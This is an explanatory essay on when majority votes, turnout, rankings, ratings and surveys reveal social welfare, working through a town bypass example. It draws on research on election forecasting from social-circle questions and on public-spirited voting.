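A vote may still pick the better option when the organiser can't measure stakes. Each resident's gain from the bypass can be written as a number, with losses negative. A majority gains if the median of these numbers is positive, and social welfare rises if the mean is positive. If residents judge their own gains correctly and vote on them, the majority therefore picks the better option exactly when the mean and the median have the same sign. In the original bypass example, the median is +1 and the mean is +0.2. When the forty lose three units each, the median is still +1 but the mean is −0.6, so the majority picks the worse option.

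Pivato calls a population "reasonable" if the mean and median agree in this way for every pair of options. The option that is best for social welfare then beats all the others in pairwise votes, so cycles like the one in the French election example cannot occur. The mean and median of any list differ by no more than its standard deviation, so they must agree, and the vote must be right, if the average gain or loss is larger than the standard deviation. In the bypass with unequal stakes, the average loss is 0.6 and the standard deviation is almost 2, so there is no such guarantee.

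Pivato also shows that large populations are very likely to be reasonable if each person's utilities are drawn independently from a suitable distribution. A bell curve qualifies, as long as the options differ in their average value. Many models in which people prefer policies close to their own ideal also qualify, if those ideals lie symmetrically around a centre. *Condorcet meets Bentham* (Pivato 2015) is the published version of the result. The result's usefulness depends on whether real stakes have such a distribution. For example, if every resident has a 60% chance of gaining one unit and a 40% chance of losing three, a larger town is more likely to choose the wrong option.

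Pivato described the agreement between majority and welfare as a mild assumption. Manski (2024), in *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo*, more cautiously works out what a vote reveals without it. Suppose well-being runs from 0 to 1 and everyone is at 0.5 when 60% vote for a new policy and 40% vote against it, all judging their own outcomes correctly. The 60% will end up between 0.5 and 1, and the 40% between 0 and 0.5, so average well-being could be anything from 0.3 to 0.8. The range always includes the present level, so even a perfectly accurate vote cannot show on its own that the policy is an improvement.

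Manski derives a rule for a planner who has to choose anyway. The planner should adopt the policy if its share of the vote exceeds current average well-being on the scale from 0 to 1. This rule minimises the largest possible welfare loss from choosing wrongly. If everyone is already at 0.7, the policy needs more than 70% of the vote, because a person can gain at most 0.3 but lose up to 0.7. The rule requires a measure of current well-being that is comparable between people, but no estimate of anyone's stakes in the new policy.

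Adjusting the majority that a proposal needs does not always help. *Garbled Elections* (Schmitz and Tröger, 2006) studies votes on whether to provide a public good, something everyone can use once it exists, such as street lighting. In the worst case, even the best majority threshold does essentially no better in a large population than deciding at random. But the best threshold becomes efficient in large populations if the average net benefit is clearly different from zero and the organiser knows a limit on how much anyone could gain or lose. Both conditions exclude cases in which a few extreme stakes could outweigh everyone else's.

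The economist Howard Bowen had considered a similar question, how much of a public good to provide, in *The Interpretation of Voting in the Allocation of Economic Resources* (1943). As Bergstrom explains in *When Does Majority Rule Supply Public Goods Efficiently?* (1981), Bowen showed that majority voting provides an efficient amount if everyone pays the same share of the cost and people's valuations of an extra unit are spread symmetrically, which makes the median valuation equal to the mean.

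Suppose five neighbours vote on a street lamp that costs £100, or £20 each. If the lamp is worth £12, £18, £24, £30 and £36 to them, three vote for it. That is the efficient result, because the lamp's total value of £120 exceeds its cost. If the values are £12, £15, £18, £30 and £75, three vote against it, although its total value is now £150.

Bergstrom points out that an uneven distribution of income can produce this kind of failure even if everyone has the same tastes and pays the same tax. If richer people are willing to pay more for lighting, a few very rich residents raise the mean valuation well above the median. Bergstrom proposes basing tax shares on income and other observable characteristics, so that people who value the good more also pay more. For an important class of societies, majority voting then gives an efficient result.

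However, efficiency here is based on what people would pay. An arrangement is efficient if no other would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. The £75 a rich neighbour would pay may represent less well-being than a poor neighbour's £18, so an efficient lamp need not be the one that adds most to social welfare.

### Turnout as a sign of intensity

When voting takes time and effort, people with more at stake have more reason to vote. The constitutional scholar John Hart Ely suggested in 1977 that elections take account of how strongly people prefer an outcome in this way. Krishna and Morgan (2012), in *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare*, prove that voluntary turnout corrects completely for unequal stakes in their model of a large election.

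In the model, each person's cost of voting is random and unrelated to which side they are on or how much they care. People vote if this cost is less than their stake times the chance that their vote decides the result. In a large election that chance is tiny, so only people with very low costs vote. Tripling someone's stake triples the highest cost they would accept, which roughly triples their probability of voting.

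In a city with the same proportions as the town, 60% would gain one unit from a bypass and 40% would lose three. If a vote on either side were equally likely to be decisive, the people who would lose from the bypass would turn out at three times the rate of those who would gain, and the bypass would be defeated by two to one. But a vote for the trailing side is more likely to be decisive, because it can turn a defeat by one vote into a tie. This raises turnout on the trailing side and narrows the gap, but it cannot reverse the result. If the side with less at stake overall were ahead, its opponents would have both more at stake and a better chance of casting the decisive vote. They would then cast more votes, so the side with less at stake could not be ahead.

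By the same argument, 10% of the electorate can defeat the other 90% if each member of the minority has more than nine times as much at stake as each member of the majority. Compulsory voting removes the effect. Requiring a larger majority for change overcorrects, since a two-thirds rule counts the interests of those who favour the status quo four times as heavily. The higher threshold doubles their weight, and turnout doubles it again because votes for the status quo are now more likely to be decisive.

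The result assumes that people vote to affect the outcome, even though one vote almost never changes it. Someone who votes out of duty or habit may turn out whatever their stakes. The result can also fail when voting is more burdensome for people with more at stake. If the people near the new route work long shifts and find voting three times as burdensome, their higher stakes don't raise their turnout, and the road passes. In the published version, Krishna and Morgan (2015) also let the size of the electorate vary widely and find that the worse option can then win unless further conditions hold.

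In *Linear Voting Rules*, Grüner and Tröger (2019) find that when voting is voluntary and takes time or effort, the best rule gives votes for the two options different weights and falls back on a default if the weighted total is too low. The best weights and threshold depend on the circumstances, so majority rule is not always best outside Krishna and Morgan's setting. High turnout on one side is some evidence that its voters have high stakes, but an organiser should first check whether voting was also easier for them.

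### Votes, rankings and ratings

With three or more options, people can rank them, and some voting rules use the rankings to estimate the intensity of their preferences. The Borda rule gives an option one point for every option ranked below it. Nitzan and Nitzan, in *Balancing Democracy*, describe this as a restricted way of expressing intensity, because the points depend only on the order and are assigned in the same way for everyone.

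Ranking the options can correct for a split vote, but it doesn't measure how much each person stands to gain or lose. Sixty people wanted a bypass but split 35 to 25 between a northern and a southern route, so no bypass won with 40 first choices. If the forty opponents are evenly divided on which road would be less bad, the Borda rule gives the northern route 115 points, the southern route 105 and no bypass 80. A road is the right choice if everyone gains or loses one unit. But if each opponent would lose three units, the rankings would be the same and the northern route would still win, even though losses would total 120 units and gains only 60.

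Pivato proves that with three options, the Borda rule comes arbitrarily close to the best choice in a large population if people's utilities come from a symmetric distribution. Approval voting, in which people mark every option they find good enough, does equally well if opinions divide sharply into good and bad. Both results assume that people with one set of preferences do not have systematically more at stake than people with another, which is not true in the bypass vote.

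Numerical ratings can record differences in people's stakes if everyone uses the numbers in the same way. Pivato's result for ratings allows for a good deal of random error. In one example, utilities span 18 units, people misjudge their own utilities, and one person's unit may represent more or less utility than another's. With 600,000 voters, the option with the highest average rating has at least a 99% chance of giving an average utility within 0.2 units of the best option's. The result requires that the errors are independent and average out to zero, and that the size of people's units does not depend on what they prefer.

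If the sixty who gain from the bypass wrote 2 for every unit of well-being and the forty who lose wrote 1, the ratings would add up to 120 on each side, and a net loss of 60 units would look like a tie. Asking more people would not correct this, because the error is shared. A habit of giving high ratings does less harm. Someone who rates everything two points too high adds the same amount to both options, so their stake, the difference between the two ratings, does not change.

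The evidence is mixed on how systematically people differ in their use of rating scales. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, asked about 3,350 online workers calibration questions designed to have the same objective answer for everyone. Their ratings still differed substantially, and the differences were correlated with demographic characteristics. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025) used an interactive slider to measure how far apart people consider neighbouring points on a scale. People differed here too, but demographic characteristics did not predict most of the differences.

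The two findings may be compatible, because they concern different habits. A person can space the points on a scale evenly and still rate everything higher than a neighbour would. Spacing matters more for estimating stakes, so the second finding is fairly reassuring. But it does not rule out small effects, or effects of traits such as numeracy and cultural background. The gainers and losers from a bypass, for example, could differ in such traits even if they have similar ages and incomes.

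One correction is to have everyone rate the same imaginary case, called an anchoring vignette. *Identifying causal effects with subjective ordinal outcomes* (2022) describes this method as a way to adjust for differences in how people report their well-being. The town could ask all its residents how much a described household would lose if lorries started passing its bedroom window. If the sixty typically answer 6 and the forty 3, the town can halve the ratings of the sixty before adding up all the ratings. This works only if both groups imagine the same household and judge their own losses by the same standard as the household's.

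### People nobody asks

Leaving people out of a vote has the same effect on the sum as giving them a weight of zero. This does no harm if they have nothing at stake. But suppose the original bypass, which adds 20 units to the town's welfare, would also send traffic through a village just outside the boundary, where 30 people would lose two units each. The town would still vote 60 to 40 for the bypass, but total welfare would fall by 40 units.

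Stockholm had a dispute of this kind in 2006, when the city held an advisory referendum on whether to make a congestion tax permanent after a trial. About 53% of valid votes were in favour. Many people in the surrounding municipalities regularly drove into the city and thought they should have a say. Fourteen of the 25 municipalities held their own referendums on roughly the same question, and about 60.2% of the votes in them were against. Berndt Rasmussen reports that about 52.5% of all the votes combined were against.

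The combined figure gives a suburban resident who rarely drives into the city the same weight as someone who lives beside one of its busiest streets, so it isn't necessarily the better estimate of social welfare. Based on the percentages, the surrounding municipalities cast about 42% of the combined vote. If supporters and opponents within each area had equal stakes on average, weighting votes by stake would change the combined result from no to yes once the average suburban voter had less than about two-fifths as much at stake as the average city voter. Judging which result was right therefore requires at least a rough estimate of how much the tax affected each group.

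The combined vote also left people out. Eleven municipalities did not vote, and the fourteen that did chose to, perhaps because opposition was stronger there. The Swedish government made the tax permanent in 2007. It argued that the decision belonged to the national government because the tax affected the whole country, most of which had not voted on it.

Being affected by a decision does not always give someone a right to take part in it, but an estimate of social welfare should still count that person's gains and losses. Berndt Rasmussen discusses an example from the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which a woman chooses which of her suitors to marry. A suitor may have a great deal at stake, possibly more than she has, but few people would let him outvote her. If she chooses someone else, the estimate should still include his loss.

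A survey does not have to reach everyone if the people it reaches represent the rest. In a random sample of 1,000 from a city of a million, each respondent represents 1,000 residents. But the result can be wrong if some groups are less likely to answer than others. Suppose 30 of the 60 people who gain one unit from the bypass return a questionnaire, but only 10 of the 40 who lose three units do. The reported gains and losses are 30 units each, so the road appears to make no difference. Multiplying the first group's answers by two and the second's by four gives the correct total, 60 − 120 = −60.

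This correction assumes that those who replied are typical of their group. If only the worst-hit households near the new route replied, the correction exaggerates the loss. It also needs at least some replies from every group. Small children and people who will move to the town in ten years cannot fill in a questionnaire, so someone else has to estimate their gains and losses if they are to count.

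## Asking people about themselves or about those they know: evidence from election forecasts

A survey can learn about people who don't reply by asking those who know them. If residents near the new route reported their neighbours' losses as well as their own, the estimate would still include households that ignored the questionnaire. Whether this improves the estimate depends on how well people judge one another, which is hard to test because nobody knows the true figure for well-being. Elections provide a better test because pollsters have asked the same people how they will vote and how others will, and both sets of answers can be compared with the vote count.

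### What averaging removes

Suppose n people each give an answer whose error has variance σ², and the errors of any two people have correlation ρ. The variance of the total error is the sum of n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

**σ²[(1 − ρ)/n + ρ]**

Only the first term in the brackets shrinks as more people answer. When 1,000 people answer on a scale from 0 to 100 and are typically off by 20 points (n = 1,000, σ = 20), the standard error of the average is 20/√1,000, or 0.6 points, if their errors are independent. If ρ is 0.05, the standard error is 4.5 points, and it would still be about 4.5 with a million people.

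A correlation of 0.05 would be very hard to notice in the answers themselves. At that correlation, each person's error has a shared part of typically 4.5 points and a personal part of typically 19.5. The thousand answers are about as informative as 20 independent ones, so an analyst who assumed independence would report a margin of error seven times too small. The formula also assumes that the shared part is as likely to be too high as too low. If people always lean the same way, that bias adds to the error.

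### Four questions about one election

Pollsters have tried four main questions:

- The *intention* question asks how the respondent will vote.
- The *social-circle* question asks what percentage of the respondent's friends, family, colleagues and other acquaintances will vote for each candidate.
- The *population* question asks what percentage of all voters will choose each candidate.
- The *expectation* question asks who will win.

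The intention question is closest to a judgment about oneself, because people answer only for themselves. The other questions draw on what respondents know about other people.

*Forecasting Elections* (Rothschild and Wolfers, 2012) compares how well people's voting intentions and their expectations of who would win predicted American presidential elections from 1952 to 2008. It uses the American National Election Studies, an academic survey that put both questions to the same people, typically a month before the vote. The data cover 345 state contests and 13,208 respondents, an average of 38 per contest. The candidate most respondents expected to carry the state did so in 279 contests, and the candidate most intended to vote for did so in 239. In the 77 contests where the two answers disagreed, the expectation was right 60 times and the intention 17 times.

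Small samples, like these of 38 people, hurt intention polls most. In national samples of roughly 700 to 1,800 people, intentions picked the winner almost as often as expectations did, in 11 of 15 elections compared with 12. The state samples were also less informative than their size suggests, because the survey interviewed people in a limited number of places. In a 2011 draft of the same paper, Rothschild and Wolfers estimated ρ at 0.030 for intentions and 0.045 for expectations. With 38 respondents, a ρ of 0.030 more than doubles the variance, so their intentions were as informative as those of about 18 independent voters.

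To forecast vote shares, Rothschild and Wolfers used past results to convert the percentage of people who expect a candidate to win into an estimate of the percentage who will vote for that candidate. By their formula, if 75% of a state's voters expect a candidate to win, the candidate should get about 60% of the vote. They also adjusted the forecasts from both expectations and voting intentions for small samples and for the survey's past lean towards the Democrats. After these adjustments, the average error was 4.2 percentage points for expectations and 5.6 for intentions.

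Britain is harder to forecast because it has more parties and the relationship between votes and seats changes. Murr, Stegmaier and Lewis-Beck (2021), in *Vote Expectations Versus Vote Intentions*, assembled 449 months of polls from 1950 to 2017 that included both questions. They used expectations to forecast each election from 1987 onwards, with a model fitted only to earlier elections, then replaced expectations with intentions in the same model. Over 230 months, the forecasts based on expectations were right about which party would win most seats 80% of the time, compared with 73% for those based on intentions. The average error in a party's share of seats was 3.9 points with expectations and 4.9 with intentions.

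### Asking about friends and family

The social-circle question falls between the other kinds because it asks about other people, but only those the respondent knows. Galesic, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2018), in *Asking about social circles improves election predictions*, added it to two American polls in 2016, run by the survey company GfK and the University of Southern California (USC), and to a French poll in 2017. Respondents estimated how many of their contacts would vote, then how those votes would divide. Bruine de Bruin, Galesic and colleagues (2022), in *Asking about Social Circles Improves Election Predictions Even with Many Political Parties*, repeated the comparison in the Netherlands and Sweden, where respondents had many more parties to keep track of. The Austrian figures for 2024 come from CSH's *Why Traditional Polls Were Wrong About Trump* (2025), an account by the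 Vienna research institute where Galesic works.

| Election | Respondents | Average error, own intention | Average error, social circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| US 2016, GfK poll | 1,822 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| US 2016, USC poll | 2,229 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| France 2017, first round | 1,003 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| France 2017, second round | 1,003 | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| Netherlands 2017 | 2,230 | 1.45 | 1.26 |
| Sweden 2018 | 1,963 | 2.20 | 1.41 |
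| Austria 2024 | 990 | 3 | 1.9 |

The errors are in percentage points of the vote, averaged over candidates or parties. The social-circle question gave smaller errors every time, though in the USC poll the difference was tiny. Galesic counts eight elections in which it improved the forecast, including the American elections of 2018, 2020 and 2024. These results come from one group of collaborators, and the Austrian survey ran too late for them to publish a forecast before the vote.

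About nine-tenths of the social-circle question's improvement in the GfK poll's average came from the minor candidates, who received 5.7% of the vote. Respondents' own intentions put these candidates at 10.6%, and their reports on their contacts put them at 6.1%. In both American polls, the social-circle question did worse than the question about respondents' own intentions at estimating the gap between Clinton and Trump, which was what most people wanted to know. Clinton won the popular vote by 2.1 points, but the circle reports put her 6.5 points ahead in the GfK poll and 3.9 points behind in the USC poll.

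The results by state were more favourable, although the polls had only about 27 and 44 respondents per state. Galesic and colleagues looked at 11 swing states. In the GfK poll, circle reports picked the right winner in nine and own intentions in five. In the USC poll, circle reports were right in eight and own intentions in seven. An aggregate of more than 3,000 ordinary state polls was right in six of the swing states, though it did better than either survey across all states.

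In 2024 the population question did slightly better than the social-circle question in both the American and the Austrian surveys. It had not done so in the earlier American elections where the group asked it, so neither question is clearly better.

### Why reports on other people help

A survey covers more people when each respondent also reports on others. If 38 randomly chosen voters in a close race state only their own intentions, the survey's estimate of a candidate's support will typically be off by 8 percentage points. If each could also report accurately on ten other randomly chosen voters, with no overlap, the survey would cover 418 people and the typical error would fall to 2.4 points.

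Rothschild and Wolfers estimated the size of these informal polls from how much respondents disagree about who will win. For a given margin of victory, the more friends each person has polled, the more respondents should name the same winner. Respondents answered as if each had seen a random poll of 11 people, which has a typical error of 15 points in the vote share. Because friends tend to vote alike, Rothschild and Wolfers think it more likely that people draw on about 20 contacts, who together are as informative as 11 randomly chosen people.

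Respondents in the same state disagreed a good deal in their forecasts, most of all in close races. If they had instead been repeating what they had all read in the news, nearly all of them would have agreed, rightly or wrongly. Rothschild and Wolfers conclude that very little of the variation in expectations came from shared information. This matters because relying on the same information would raise ρ.

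Asking about social circles increases the effective sample by less than these figures suggest. In the GfK poll, the standard error of Clinton's share was 1.22 points for own intentions and 0.78 for circle reports. Achieving the same reduction with more interviews would have required about two and a half times as many respondents, not 11 times. This is probably because social circles are one-sided. In August 2016, both Clinton's and Trump's eventual voters said that about 70% of their contacts who would vote shared their choice.

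The lower standard error measures only random error. For the gap between the two candidates, it was at most about 1.6 points, but the circle reports missed the gap by 4.4 points. An error that large is hard to explain by chance, so the respondents probably tended to err in the same direction.

Reports on others can also cover people whom polls miss, such as those who never answer surveys, and can correct for what respondents get wrong about themselves. Before the first round of the French election, people's statements about their own plans implied a turnout of 90%, while their reports on their contacts implied 75%. Actual turnout was 76%. People may find it easier to admit that their friends won't vote than to admit that they won't vote themselves.

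The same reasoning suggests that asking people about those they know would reveal hidden support for controversial parties, but the evidence for this is weaker. Bruine de Bruin and colleagues found that it did not significantly improve forecasts for the populist parties in the Netherlands and Sweden, perhaps because voters there were not embarrassed to support them.

Asking people about their contacts has a further advantage that applies only to forecasting. People influence each other's votes, so the views of a respondent's contacts can indicate how the respondent will vote later. Among 1,263 people who answered the USC survey repeatedly, reports about contacts had moved towards Trump by September 2016. The respondents' own intentions still favoured Clinton at that point, but more of them ended up voting for Trump.

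Asking people about others still requires a good sample. Galesic and colleagues warn that if the respondents are unrepresentative, their social circles probably will be too. Rothschild and Wolfers did get good forecasts from one-sided samples, but they first had to subtract each party's habitual optimism, which they measured by comparing past expectations with past results. After this correction, the expectations of Democrats alone gave an average error of 5.0 points and those of Republicans alone 4.8, both smaller than the error from everyone's voting intentions.

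### Where the advantage disappears

About 71% of the American respondents expected their own candidate to carry their state. Polling a small circle that includes oneself can produce this result, because people who do so will tend to find their own side ahead. Rothschild and Wolfers calculate that this explains about half of the difference in expectations between the two parties' supporters. The rest could come from wishful thinking, which largely cancels out when the sample has the right mix of supporters.

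Expectations were also less useful long before an election. In a second collection of polls from several countries, Rothschild and Wolfers found that expectations were right about the winner 83% of the time in the last 90 days, against 76% for intentions. More than 180 days ahead, expectations were right 48% of the time and intentions 63%. They were unsure why. Their table shows that the reversal comes entirely from 86 Australian polls, which covered only two elections. Without those polls, expectations were right 65% of the time and intentions 61%. The reversal is therefore weak evidence of a general rule, but it shows that a large majority can be wrong about the same election for months.

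Something similar happened in Britain before Labour's victory in 1997. According to Murr and colleagues, forecasts based on expectations were right about the winner in only 15% of the months before that election, compared with 62% for forecasts based on intentions. Labour had lost the previous four elections, and people may have been slow to believe it would win this one. But before the 2015 election, forecasts based on expectations were right in every month, compared with 37% of months for those based on intentions.

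Expectations also produced a poor forecast in 2017. Elections Etc's *How did the election forecasts do in 2017?* (2019) lists Murr and colleagues' expectation-based forecast of 361 Conservative seats. The party won 318 and lost its majority. The closest forecast, at 302, came from YouGov's statistical model of a large poll of voting intentions. Two years later, *Citizen forecasting 2019* (Murr, Stegmaier and Lewis-Beck, 2019) predicted 360 seats for the Conservatives and 190 for Labour, and the parties won 365 and 202.

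Citizens' forecasts can have high success rates partly because some seats are easy to predict. A respondent can get a safe seat right by remembering who won last time. Johnston, Hartman and Pattie, in *Predicting general election outcomes*, point out that few safe British seats change hands, and ask whether citizens' forecasts also work in marginal ones.

The expectation question failed in 2016 as well. USC's respondents gave Clinton a 53.4% chance of winning and Trump 42.5%. Galesic and colleagues suggest that respondents were repeating media forecasts of a comfortable Clinton victory. If so, they were relying on the kind of shared information that Rothschild and Wolfers had found to matter little in earlier elections. People rely less on the news when they answer the social-circle question, because they can use what their friends have told them.

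But what people know about their friends can be out of date. In the Netherlands, the social-circle question did worse than the intention question for mid-sized parties, with an average error of 3.5 points compared with 2.2. The main reason was the Labour Party, which fell from 38 seats to 9. It won 5.7% of the vote, but respondents expected 14% of their contacts to vote for it. Some may have been thinking of friends who had supported Labour in the past.

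A single survey with a better question does not necessarily beat the average of many ordinary ones. Before the first round of the French election, the average of 20 conventional polls was off by 0.8 points, while the estimate from the single poll's questions about people's social circles was off by 1.2.

An American forecast from 2024 shows how else forecasts can go wrong. Between May and July, Thompson-Collart, Cadieux and colleagues, in *Lessons Learned*, asked 1,607 people how likely Donald Trump, Joe Biden and Robert F. Kennedy Jr. were to win. On average, respondents thought Trump the most likely winner nationally and in all seven states the researchers treated as competitive. Biden then withdrew, so the forecast was about a contest that never took place, and *Lessons Learned* recommends asking about parties instead of candidates.

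They also turned the likelihoods into vote shares by dividing each candidate's likelihood by the total. One version gave Trump 80% of the vote in North Carolina, which is implausible for a competitive state. Likelihoods can overstate a candidate's vote share because people can be very confident that the candidate will win narrowly.

### What carries over to welfare

The arithmetic of averaging applies to any quantity, so reports on other people could also improve an estimate of welfare, even if people judge their acquaintances quite badly. Suppose 60% of residents in a large city would gain one unit of welfare from a bypass and 40% would lose one. If 100 randomly chosen residents report on themselves, each with a typical error of half a unit, the average of their reports is typically off by 0.11 units. If each instead reports on ten randomly chosen acquaintances, with errors four times as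 large, the average is typically off by 0.07 units.

This assumes that the errors are independent, which is doubtful. Someone who thinks that complaints about traffic noise are exaggerated will probably underrate the losses of all ten acquaintances. Suppose everybody judges their own outcome correctly but sees only half of other people's losses. The true average is 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2, but reports on other people average 0.6 − 0.2 = +0.4. If each resident reports on themselves and nine others, the combined average is +0.38, nearly twice the true gain, even though the survey covers ten times as many people.

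Forecasters can discover and correct such errors because every election ends with a count. Rothschild and Wolfers used past results to turn expectations into vote shares and to remove each party's optimism. A council can't do the same because it has no list of true welfare gains from earlier bypasses. It can measure how much the answers vary, but that doesn't reveal an error everyone shares. At best it can check part of the answer, for example by comparing what people say about their neighbours' journey times with measured times.

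People may also know their friends' votes better than their friends' well-being, because a vote is a single choice that many people talk about, while a change in well-being is a matter of degree and often private. Galesic and colleagues cite earlier research in which people estimated how common traits such as health problems were. On average, their estimates for their own contacts were closer to the national percentage than their estimates for the whole population. But it is easier to know that a friend is ill than to know how much a new road would help or harm that friend.

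A forecast can also be right because it reproduces voters' mistakes. Friends of the eleven residents who believed the rumour about flooded cellars could have predicted correctly that the bypass would lose, but their forecast would have been no better as evidence about welfare than the vote itself. A welfare survey therefore has to ask how an outcome would affect the respondent's acquaintances, not what those acquaintances want or how they would vote.

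The survey also has to ask how large the effect would be, because some people have more at stake than others. People also differ in how many social circles they belong to. If residents near the new route have fewer acquaintances in town than those on the main road, they will appear in fewer reports, and the survey will give their losses too little weight.

Reports on acquaintances are most useful as an addition to people's answers about themselves, particularly when the sample is small or some groups rarely reply. Keeping the two sets separate lets researchers check one against the other. If residents near the new route report an average loss of three units for themselves, but their acquaintances estimate that loss at one, then at least one group is making a shared error.

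## Asking people what would be best for everyone

A survey that asks residents about ten acquaintances could also ask what would be best for the whole town. Residents could then allow for some people having more at stake than others, and could count people who have no vote, such as small children and those in the village outside the boundary. If each of the forty who would lose from the bypass has three times as much at stake as each of the sixty who would gain, the road lowers welfare. Residents who vote on self-interest and make no mistakes would still approve it by 60 to 40. If they instead judged correctly what was best for everyone, they would reject it by 100 to 0.

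Few people will put their own interests aside completely, so the case for the social question is stronger if it also works for people who put them aside only partly.

### How partial concern for others limits the damage

Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang (2023), in *Distortion Under Public-Spirited Voting*, model voters who mix the two judgments. A voter's public spirit is a weight γ between 0 and 1, and the voter values each option at

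**(1 − γ) × own utility + γ × average utility of all voters.**

With γ at 0, the voter considers only self-interest. With γ at 1, only social welfare matters.

In the Cambridge housing example, a tenth of residents are renters, who would each gain 100 units if the proposal passed. The rest are homeowners, who would each gain one unit if it failed. Passing it is therefore better by an average of 9.1 units per resident. A homeowner votes against it only if (1 − γ) × 1 is more than γ × 9.1, which requires a γ below about 0.10. If all homeowners give the average slightly more weight than that, the proposal passes unanimously. Less public spirit is needed when a selfish majority would do more harm. If each renter stood to gain 1,000 units, for example, a γ of 0.01 would be enough.

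For this reason, any positive γ puts a limit on distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable welfare to the welfare of the winner. Suppose there are two options and the worse one wins. Let W be its average utility and B the average utility of the better option, with no utility below zero. People who voted for the winner must each get at least γ(B − W)/(1 − γ) from it, or the gap in average welfare would have outweighed their private gain. At least half the voters chose it, so W is at least half that amount. Rearranging gives

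**B/W ≤ 1 + 2(1 − γ)/γ.**

The limit is 19 when γ is 0.1, 7 when it is 0.25 and 3 when it is 0.5. If voters differ, the formula uses the lowest γ among them, so it gives no limit if even one voter is selfish. Flanigan and colleagues show that a limit still holds with some selfish voters, and that it rises gradually as their share grows. If a quarter of the voters are selfish and the rest have a γ of 0.5, the limit rises from 3 to 5. There is no limit once half are selfish, because they could then make up the whole winning side.

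Voters can still make bad decisions within these limits. In the bypass example with unequal stakes, each of the sixty residents who gain weighs a private gain of one unit against an average loss of 0.6, and votes for the road unless γ exceeds 0.625. The road would therefore still be approved if residents cared equally about themselves and the average.

With more than two options, the guarantee depends on the voting rule. Copeland's rule elects the option that beats the most others in pairwise votes. When γ is 0.5, its limit is 9 for any number of options. This is the square of the two-option limit, because the winner may have lost to the best option and only beaten another option that beat the best one. If the option with the most first choices wins, the limit is 5 with four options and 101 with a hundred. If the option with the fewest last places wins, there is no limit for any γ below 1,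 because an option can win even when hardly anyone ranks it above the best one.

More public spirit can make a particular decision worse. Suppose eleven residents rank three sites for a clinic. Six of them would get 10 units from site A, nothing from B and 0.1 from C. The other five would get nothing from A, 10 from B and 5 from C. Site A is best, with 60 units in total to B's 50. If everyone ranks the sites by self-interest, A wins under the Borda rule with 12 points, to 11 for C and 10 for B. If γ is 0.1, the six move B above C, which is the better order for the group, but B then wins with 16 points to A's 12. Flanigan and colleagues prove that, among voting rules that never elect an option everyone ranks below some other, only a dictatorship rules out such reversals. They cannot happen with two options, because more public spirit can only move votes to the better one.

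*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses the same weight to describe how much personal loss people will accept from an AI system in exchange for a social gain. Someone with a γ of 0.25 accepts losing one unit if the social gain, measured as a weighted average, is at least three units.

### What voters need to know

The model assumes that voters know the average utility of every option as well as their own. Flanigan and colleagues doubt that most people could put useful numbers on either, so they also calculate how the limit changes when the estimates are wrong by some factor. If voters with a γ of 0.5 may overrate the average utility of one option by a factor of two relative to another, the limit for two options rises from 3 to 6. Even if voters are completely unselfish, with a γ of 1, the limit equals the factor by which their estimates may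 be wrong.

No finite factor can account for a group that voters overlook altogether. Homeowners who had never thought about the renters would estimate the value of the housing proposal at zero, and no amount of public spirit would change their votes.

Flanigan and colleagues recommend deliberation, in which residents hear about one another's needs before they vote. They cite evidence that deliberation can increase public spirit, and they expect it to improve people's estimates too. An organiser who learned everyone's stakes from this could choose the best option directly, but Flanigan and colleagues think this could seem undemocratic, because voters should decide for themselves how much the common good counts.

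Even when people have good information about each option separately, their rankings may not show which choice is best for everyone. In participatory budgeting, residents vote on which public projects to fund from a fixed budget. Suppose a town has £90,000, enough for either one swimming pool or nine playgrounds at £10,000 each. If the pool is worth 10 units of welfare and each playground 9, the playgrounds are worth 81 together, so they are the better choice. If each playground is worth only 0.1, they are worth 0.9 together, and the pool is better. Well-informed, unselfish residents would rank the pool above a single playground in both cases, so their rankings cannot show which to build.

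Bedaywi, Flanigan and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Distortion of Public-Spirited Participatory Budgeting* that this problem grows with the number of projects: even when voters are public-spirited, the lowest distortion that any rule can guarantee from such rankings without using chance rises in proportion to that number. They suggest asking people to rank whole packages that fit the budget, such as the pool or all nine playgrounds. If the packages are chosen carefully, distortion grows only with the square root of the number of projects, and this takes no more packages than there are projects. They achieve lower distortion still with two rounds, in which people first rank the projects and then rank a few packages built from those rankings.

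### Voting for what others want

Some people try to be unselfish by voting for whatever the rest of the group seems to prefer. Maly, Nardi and Terzopoulou (2025), in *Sociotropic Behavior in Voting*, study voters who do this and ignore their own preferences entirely. They call such voting sociotropic, a word political scientists normally use for voting based on the state of the national economy.

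One of their examples can be read as four friends choosing a film. Two rank the films a, c, d, b, and the other two rank them b, c, d, a. Under the Borda rule, honest votes choose c, everyone's second choice. Suppose instead that each friend ranks the films by how many of the other three like each one best. The first two then put b on top, and the other two put a on top. Films a and b tie for first place, though each is the last choice of half the group. All four friends were right about the others' tastes, but they counted only first choices and so missed that c was acceptable to everyone.

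Unselfish voters can also improve the results of a crude voting rule if they take the others' full rankings into account. Maly and colleagues simulated elections with 31 voters and 30 candidates, and looked at cases where one candidate would have beaten every other in a pairwise vote but did not get the most first choices. When everyone instead voted according to the pairwise contests among the other voters, that candidate won in at least 98% of these cases. However, the simulated voters knew everyone else's complete ranking, and a real group that knew this much could work out the result without a vote.

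### How people vote when the stakes are known

Researchers can't tell from ordinary election results how far people vote for the common good, because they don't know what each voter stands to gain. An experiment can fix those gains in advance. *Selfish and Cooperative Voting* (2020) reports three online experiments in which participants voted on a road for an imaginary village of six artisans and four farmers. Participants were assigned their roles at random and received one cent for each piece of gold they earned. Artisans always earned more from the southern road and farmers from the northern one.

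| Experiment | North: each artisan / farmer | South: each artisan / farmer | Village total, north / south | Artisans voting north |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 / 50 | 65 / 25 | 500 / 490 | 64% |
| 2 | 45 / 50 | 55 / 35 | 470 / 470 | 47% |
| 3 | 45 / 50 | 55 / 10 | 470 / 370 | 79% |

More than 90% of the farmers voted for the northern road each time, so self-interest clearly affected the artisans' votes. But if all the artisans had voted selfishly, the southern road would have won by six votes to four in every village. At the observed voting rates, the northern road would usually win, and in the third experiment that would be worth 100 cents to the village.

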